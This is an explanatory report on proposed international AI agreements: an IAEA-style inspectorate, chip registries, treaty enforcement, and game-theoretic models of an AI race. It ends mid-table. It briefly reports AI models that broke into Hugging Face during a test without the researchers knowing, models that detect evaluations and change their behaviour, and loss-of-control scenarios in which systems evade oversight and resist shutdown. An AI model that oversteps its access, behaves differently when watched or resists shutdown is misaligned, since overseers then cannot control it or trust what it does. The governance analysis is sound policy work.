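# International agreements on advanced AI: an IAEA-style agency, transparency treaties, joint safety research and agreed pauses

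## What problem are these proposals meant to solve?

International agreements on advanced AI would have states jointly inspect, limit or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers, company heads, campaigners and some governments have proposed versions since 2023, and most fall into four types. The first is an agency with inspectors, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; OpenAI's leaders called for such a body in 2023. The second is a treaty that obliges developers, through their governments, to disclose what they are building and allow outside safety audits. The third is joint research by rival countries on making AI safe. The fourth, supported by the signatories of several open letters among others, is an agreed pause, which would halt some defined part of AI development for a fixed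 time or until a condition is met.

### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all of them. People use these terms loosely. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll's definition required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

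Developers train a frontier system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a network of billions of numbers, called weights, and run a program that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the network's output improves. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it uses. The processing power that performs them is called compute.

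A training run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about forty times as much compute, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick in this field, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its rated speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 250 years for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and two thousand would need under seven weeks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends hold, a leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost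 $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

Such chips are scarce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts mixed chips by their computing capacity relative to one H100. According to *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, yet demand still exceeds supply. This bottleneck matters to anyone drafting a treaty because inspectors can count thousands of chips in a building with its own power supply, whereas software can be copied at no cost.

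### The dangers

The strictest proposals are meant to prevent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses this term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The report drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel.

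Scher and colleagues begin their argument for taking this seriously with how AI systems are trained. An automated process sets the weights, so nobody can write a goal into a system directly or be certain what goal it has acquired. Meanwhile, developers keep making systems better at long tasks. A system that pursued an unintended goal competently enough might resist human interference, because people who can switch it off can also stop it from reaching the goal. Researchers working on alignment try to make systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, but they do not yet have a method that Scher and colleagues would trust at superhuman levels of ability.

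There is some evidence of the milder forms. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The incident shows that current systems will cross boundaries while working on an assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence that a future system would permanently disempower humanity.

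Even if AI stays under human control, people could use capable systems to launch large cyberattacks, design new biological weapons or run a police state. The remaining danger is war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumption behind most calls to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require defeating nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. A government could therefore want an agreement even if it doesn't believe that AI will escape control.

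### How far experts disagree

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed them since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers put the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5% a year earlier. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

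These numbers should be treated with caution. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses and only 10% produced a response, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less. The answers also depended heavily on wording: respondents gave even odds to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave the same odds to the automation of every occupation only by 2098.

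Individual statements vary even more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* reports his remark alongside the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects everyone to die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

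In the Cybernews poll, on the other hand, 48.5% of respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 29% expected it to be bad. But 30% of the same small sample found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. At least a few respondents must therefore expect a good outcome while taking the danger seriously.

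Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is far above what governments tolerate elsewhere, for instance in nuclear power. The comparison fairly conveys the stakes, but the nuclear industry can estimate its risks from operating records and component failures, while the 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened.

### Why neither side wants to stop alone

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to halt work towards superintelligence or race to build it. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are Katzke and Futerman's, arranged so that a country that halts alone gets 0, as their argument requires.

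| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries much prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race, but A does better by halting only if B halts too (10 against 2). If B races, A does better by racing (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or trust dilemma. The mutual halt and the mutual race are both stable, so two countries that distrust each other can get stuck in the race.

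How much A needs to trust B depends on A's payoff from racing while B halts. If that payoff is 2 and A thinks B will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should halt if *p* is greater than 1/9. If the payoff were 9, *p* would have to be greater than 1/2.

Now raise the prize to 12.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
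| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 10 by halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the assurance game only in that a side does better by racing while the other halts than it does if both halt.

Checking compliance helps in both games. In the assurance game it raises *p*, because a country that can see its rival halting has no reason to race. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that country would still race, since racing gives it 12 rather than 10. If the game is repeated, however, checking shortens the time during which a country can gain from cheating. Suppose the payoffs arrive yearly and B responds to a detected breach by racing as well. If B detects A's cheating after one year, A gets 12 once and then 1 a year, a total of 21 over the first ten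 years, compared with 100 for keeping the agreement. Detection also makes penalties possible, and a penalty worth more than 2 turns the second table into an assurance game. These calculations no longer hold if one undetected year of racing is enough to win outright.

Researchers disagree about which table describes the real situation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down for safety loses ground. This result depends largely on the formula having no term for a disaster that strikes both countries. Katzke and Futerman include such a disaster and arrive at the assurance game.

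Whether a halt could hold can depend on the chance of disaster, which experts dispute. If the lone racer gets 12 when it keeps control and 0 when it doesn't, racing alone is worth less on average than the 10 from a mutual halt once the chance of losing control exceeds one in six. If losing control counts as −100, that threshold drops to just under 2%.

More elaborate models give similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the severity of that catastrophe, the gap between the two states and the winner's advantage. When the harm is low, fear of the rival drives both states to race, especially if they are nearly level. When it is higher, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, and when it is higher still, both halt out of self-interest. The paper is a preprint that has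 not passed peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, it finds limited room for a moratorium at present.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms and think their results might carry over to the United States and China. In the kind of equilibrium they mainly study, the firms can only race when the risk of disaster is low, can either race or show restraint when it is moderate, and can only show restraint when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

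A government's decision to build superintelligence depends on the risks it perceives. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building looks safer. A verified halt that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

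### Who holds the chips and the models

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, and roughly 18% elsewhere. Many articles still quote 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which Epoch AI calculated for large chip clusters in May 2025. The two estimates measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that China's share fell.

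China's figure is less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate excludes computing capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US export rules generally permit. Domestic production fills little of the gap so far. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

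AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from such companies. An inspector who wanted to know how a rented chip was being used would therefore have to deal with both its owner and the company renting it.

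The leading models come from American companies, with Chinese ones close behind. Poleg shows in *Old/New*, using Epoch AI's database, that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Most proposals for a halt therefore start with the United States and China, but they must also cover other countries.

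### Treaties and voluntary commitments

A treaty creates obligations between states under international law, and governments that ratify it usually need domestic legislation to make companies comply. A company or government can rewrite or drop its own voluntary commitments. Diplomatic talks, such as those between the United States and China on AI, create no legal obligations unless they produce a binding agreement. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but that each company chooses its own and some move them under competitive pressure.

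A binding treaty can require very little of governments. Miailhe gives the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Researchers announced the ozone hole weeks later, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol added binding limits.

Signing an agreement also does not solve the problem in the payoff tables. A government that breaks a public promise loses some credibility, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They rely instead on verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing but does not change the payoffs.

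## What does the IAEA do, and how much of it carries over to AI?

For more than sixty years, the IAEA has done the kind of checking that Katzke and Futerman rely on. It calls its accounting, monitoring and inspection measures "safeguards".

### From the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

The earliest plan for controlling nuclear technology went much further than inspection. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, countries would have handed the technology to an international organisation that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that study the plan attribute its failure to early Cold War tension, fears of losing sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.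 The Soviet Union also saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, since only the United States had the bomb. China could object to a halt in frontier AI on the same grounds, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, was more modest. Its job under its Statute is to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to check, so far as it can, that countries do not use its help for military purposes. Its first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors, their fuel and small research facilities, and bound only countries that signed an agreement including them.

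The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to nuclear energy and were promised access to equipment, materials and know-how. The countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty also forbids its parties to export nuclear material, or specialised equipment for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material, so a country that refuses inspection risks losing its suppliers.

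The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Unlike the treaty's other members, these five do not have to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each instead gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses some to inspect. An AI inspectorate would need its strongest powers in the United States and China, but the IAEA offers little precedent for intrusive inspection of either. Negotiators would have to look to bilateral arms-control treaties for that.

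Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

For two decades the IAEA concentrated on material that countries had declared. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered undeclared material at undeclared sites, and in 1997 the agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol. Adoption is voluntary. Countries that adopt it report more, including on their uranium mines, and let inspectors into more places. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements and 137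 also had an Additional Protocol. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material.

### How safeguards work

A country begins by declaring what it has. Under a rule from 1992, it must send the IAEA design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Previously, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Each facility then submits a list of its nuclear material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item.

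Inspectors check that the quantities add up. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 103 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The gap could be measurement error, because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly, so the IAEA tests whether it is too large for error to explain. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, and used two target probabilities for detecting a real diversion, 90% and 20%. Even the lower target is useful against repeated diversions. Inspectors with an independent 20% chance of catching each of five diversions would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one.

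The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements of material. A missing seal counts as an anomaly, and so does refusing an inspector entry. The IAEA can treat something as an anomaly once inspectors can no longer be confident that all the material is still there, without having to show that any is missing.

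On routine inspections, IAEA inspectors count items, take measurements and samples, and compare the results with the plant's records. They make some visits at random and at short notice. If a country's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may include places outside the routine programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure. If one party suspects a site in another country, inspectors can begin a challenge inspection there within 12 hours of giving notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024).

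The findings go to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board decides that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can cut off the agency's assistance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. It can also recommend suspending the country's membership rights, but suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member country has a seat. Wasil points out that the agency cannot intervene directly. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto them.

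### How much material, and how quickly

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material should worry them. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the quantities below and estimates how long a country with all the necessary facilities ready would take to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition and applied where the agency had not ruled out undeclared activities.

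| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
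| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These numbers are partly compromises. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts in about ten days, while the IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion within a month. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. But the physics behind the quantities does not change, and the uranium figures have stood since 1980.

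### The record in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA failed to detect a weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the declared material at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspectors had checked what Iraq declared and had little scope to look for anything else. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure.

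Detection worked better in North Korea. In 1992, soon after the country admitted inspectors, the inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had separated. The IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board referred the case to the Security Council. A deal with the United States then froze the country's plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006, even though other governments had known about the problem for more than a decade.

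Iran's case includes both kinds of failure. Wasil recounts that Iran secretly began an illegal programme around the turn of the century, and that Iranian whistleblowers, not inspectors, revealed it. The IAEA then investigated, found a violation and reported Iran to the Security Council. The resulting sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran later exceeded them, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month.

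The IAEA got better at finding violations after 1991, but enforcement still depended on what the most powerful governments were willing to do. Without inspectors, the result can be worse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme.

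### Which tools have an AI counterpart?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools one by one. For each, Krawec asks how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. The paper leaves aside whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI", which is the focus of most writing on the subject.

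The easiest IAEA tool to copy for AI is its database of published information. Twice a day, software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items. An AI version could gather information on model releases, research, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without government permission.

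Some countries voluntarily report extra information to the IAEA, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests that they add incident reports and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This would depend on the companies' goodwill, although the threat of legislation might help.

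The AI counterpart to a nuclear plant's list of its nuclear material would be a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low, because companies would submit such inventories only to a body with the power to demand them.

The IAEA treats material accounting as its most important measure and uses published information to corroborate it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty soon, because using published information is the easiest part to copy. It would still be useful, since the IAEA compares countries' declarations with inspectors' findings and outside information, which makes a false declaration harder to sustain.

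In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for an international AI agency and proposes counterparts to several other tools. The table combines the two sets of proposals.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of models, research and chip shipments (Krawec) | Incomplete coverage |
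| Voluntary reporting | Incident reports and red-teaming results (Krawec) | Companies can stop |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential inventory of data-centre hardware (Krawec) | No agency can demand it yet |
| Records of material moving between sites | Registry of chips from factory to destruction (Belfield) | Smuggling |
| Routine inspections | Visits to the largest data centres to examine randomly chosen chips (Belfield) | Trade secrets |
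| Seals | Checks that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on chips (Belfield) | The chips need such features first |
| Samples that reveal traces of nuclear material | Satellite images of heat, to estimate a site's energy use (Krawec) | Chips are not radioactive |

The IAEA model carries over best to chips and data centers. Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, requires a scarce input and a large industrial site. Chips may be easier to track at the source than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The relevant advanced chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They also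 go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost access to new ones would soon fall behind.

But Belfield was too optimistic about smuggling. In 2024 he wrote that most assessments found it relatively small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, which suggests that tracking chips after they leave the factory is much harder than counting factories.

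### Where the match fails

Material accounting works because if someone removes plutonium from a plant, the plant's records no longer match its stock. A trained model is a file, so someone can copy its weights and leave the original in place, and a count of chips would not reveal the copying. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware but acknowledge that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. An agency that relied on counting chips would therefore have to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, since it could do little once copies had spread.

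There is also no agreed dangerous quantity for AI. Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that. Both figures are stand-ins for a model's abilities, which developers often discover only after training. The IAEA's experience suggests that a rough number can still be useful, since its inspectors have worked for decades with a plutonium figure that the US Department of Energy considers twice as high as it should be.

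A bigger difficulty is that the right threshold changes over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1980, whereas better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If those methods halved the compute needed each year, after three years a run just under 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model that would once have taken almost 8 × 10²⁶. A threshold meant to stop a particular dangerous ability would therefore have to keep falling, but the thresholds Belfield describes are supposed to rise so that they catch only the few largest models. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

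An agency that inspected AI models would face a problem that nuclear inspectors do not, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost argues that full access to the weights and training records does not solve this. An agency could therefore be more confident about how many chips a company has than about what its models would do.

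### The dispute over the analogy

The IAEA comparison became popular in 2023 and drew criticism almost at once. Belfield answers three common objections.

Some critics argue that an agency needs agreement about the danger, and that such agreement existed for nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but does not exist for AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will show how serious the danger is. This reply is persuasive for misuse, because testers can measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack. It is weaker for loss of control, because that dispute is about systems that nobody has built.

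Other critics say that inspectors cannot control software as they control uranium. Belfield agrees that this is true of a finished model, but not of training one, which takes expensive equipment and a lot of power. His reply holds as long as dangerous models need very large training runs and their weights are not copied elsewhere.

Belfield rejects the objection that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. The record since 1991 mostly supports him on detection, but less so on enforcement. To enforce an AI agreement, he would deny advanced chips to countries that do not comply. That might work against most countries, but probably less well against the United States, which designs the leading chips, or China, which increasingly makes its own.

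Hatz lists further objections, including the speed of AI development and the leading role of private companies. Speed is the more serious objection. The IAEA approved its model for comprehensive safeguards agreements in 1971, fourteen years after its founding, and Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. Private ownership matters less, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors and holds governments responsible for them. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

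Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI and considers chips easier to monitor than nuclear material. But his *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran, argues that such an agency would not prevent crises by itself. It would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. In Iran, he writes, the IAEA largely had the access it needed and a reputation for neutrality, and nobody seriously doubted its main findings, but war still broke out. Iran is an imperfect test, because inspectors had lost some of their access by then. Brundage also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the United States had stayed in the nuclear deal. If so, inspection can help to keep the peace when the parties also have terms they are willing to keep.

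Whether Iran had decided to build a weapon remained in dispute. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium far more easily than they can establish a government's intentions. Brundage expects a similar gap in AI. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but it would struggle to track the largest thousand, or to find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

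An AI agency might also have very little time to respond. The Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if it started building one. Brundage thinks that some critical changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. An agency could rely on periodic visits, as the IAEA does, for activities that take months, but changes that take hours would require continuous monitoring and governments that had decided in advance how to respond.

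## What would an international AI agency be empowered to do?

In mid-2023, academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General called for an IAEA for AI. Belfield recalls that nobody had a substantive plan for one, although OpenAI listed the powers it had in mind.

### OpenAI's proposal in 2023 and 2026

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, expected that any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would eventually need to answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and individual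 countries would still decide questions such as what an AI system may say.

The three authors gave no number for the threshold and did not say who would run the authority or what would happen to a country that refused to join. They also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects into one or agree to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year. That limit would need an agreed measure of capability, which they did not offer.

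OpenAI imagined creating the agency in stages. Companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them law. OpenAI did not want a ban, because stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. But its own proposal would need some of the same surveillance, because an authority has to find every project above the threshold, whether to license it or to forbid it.

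Altman still supports an agency. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world "may need something like the IAEA" and that it should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026). In July he made a more specific proposal in the Financial Times. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026) describes it as a US-led international forum that would set safety standards, publish impartial analysis of what AI systems can do, and supervise the companies building them. Countries that followed its standards would get stable access to the most advanced models.

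The July version adds a leader and a reward. The reward was topical because the United States had been restricting foreign access to American models. ECO says that Anthropic limited access to two of its models outside the country in early June, and restored one about a month later after reaching an agreement with the US government. Other countries might well join a forum to avoid losing access in this way, but they would be relying on Washington to supervise its own companies and to keep supplying the models. China would gain much less because it has good models of its own.

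Progress through the stages has been slow. Three years later, in June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for US federal rules, so it was still arguing for the national step in the country that matters most.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield also starts with national rules. Companies would have to notify their government before a frontier training run, describe how they protect their systems from theft, report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests. These duties would become stricter as AI became more dangerous. Companies could need the government's permission for a training run instead of only having to give notice, and the government could gain a veto over release instead of only seeing test results. Security might need the most work. The research organisation RAND defines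 five levels of protection for model weights. In 2024 no company met the third level, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a hostile state needs the fourth or fifth.

An International AI Agency would then turn the national rules into common standards, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and help its members use and research AI. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. It would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised, and send inspectors to data centres only much later.

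The penalty for breaking the rules would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports. A country that came back into compliance could buy chips again. Belfield thinks the agreement would need the active support of only a few governments, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also stop countries from using lax rules to attract developers.

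"Chips for Peace", a similar plan published in Lawfare, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI and its supply chains to form a group. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.

These plans leave out China, the country that an agreement most needs to include besides the United States. Belfield would like an agency that covers every major developer, but he expects one made up of American allies, because of rivalry with China, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that the chip agreement would at least give China a way to earn access, though China would have to follow rules that its rivals had written. The national measures that the plans build on have also weakened since he wrote. He counted a 2023 American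 executive order among the first steps, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries whose regulators properly applied international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization plays a roughly similar role, auditing national aviation authorities and leaving them to inspect the aircraft. Belfield contrasts certifying countries with his own proposal, an agency that would monitor individual companies and computing clusters.

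Trade restrictions would give countries an incentive to get certified. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods whose supply chains involved AI, and could also stop selling those countries chips. The import ban would give some power to importers as well as chip makers, so a large market such as the EU could put pressure on a country that makes its own chips. AI may soon have some part in making almost everything, so a ban would be a very strong threat, but it would also be expensive for the countries imposing it, and customs officers would struggle to tell which goods it covered.

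Trager and colleagues also drew on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. It has countries review one another and publishes lists of those with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating these standards, argues in Fortune (2026) that the FATF is a better model for AI than a treaty body because AI, like finance, is controlled by competing private companies that operate across borders. The FATF changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for countries to ratify a treaty.

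I think the best argument for this approach is its speed. But controls on money laundering are worthwhile even if plenty of dirty money gets through, whereas a single failure could defeat the purpose of rules meant to prevent loss of control of a superintelligence.

The three designs compare as follows.

| | OpenAI (2023) | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Projects that could lead to superintelligence | Frontier developers and large data centres, through their governments | Countries, which regulate their own developers |
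| What triggers oversight | A capability or compute threshold, with no number given | Training compute, at first 10²⁶ FLOP | A country's need for certification |
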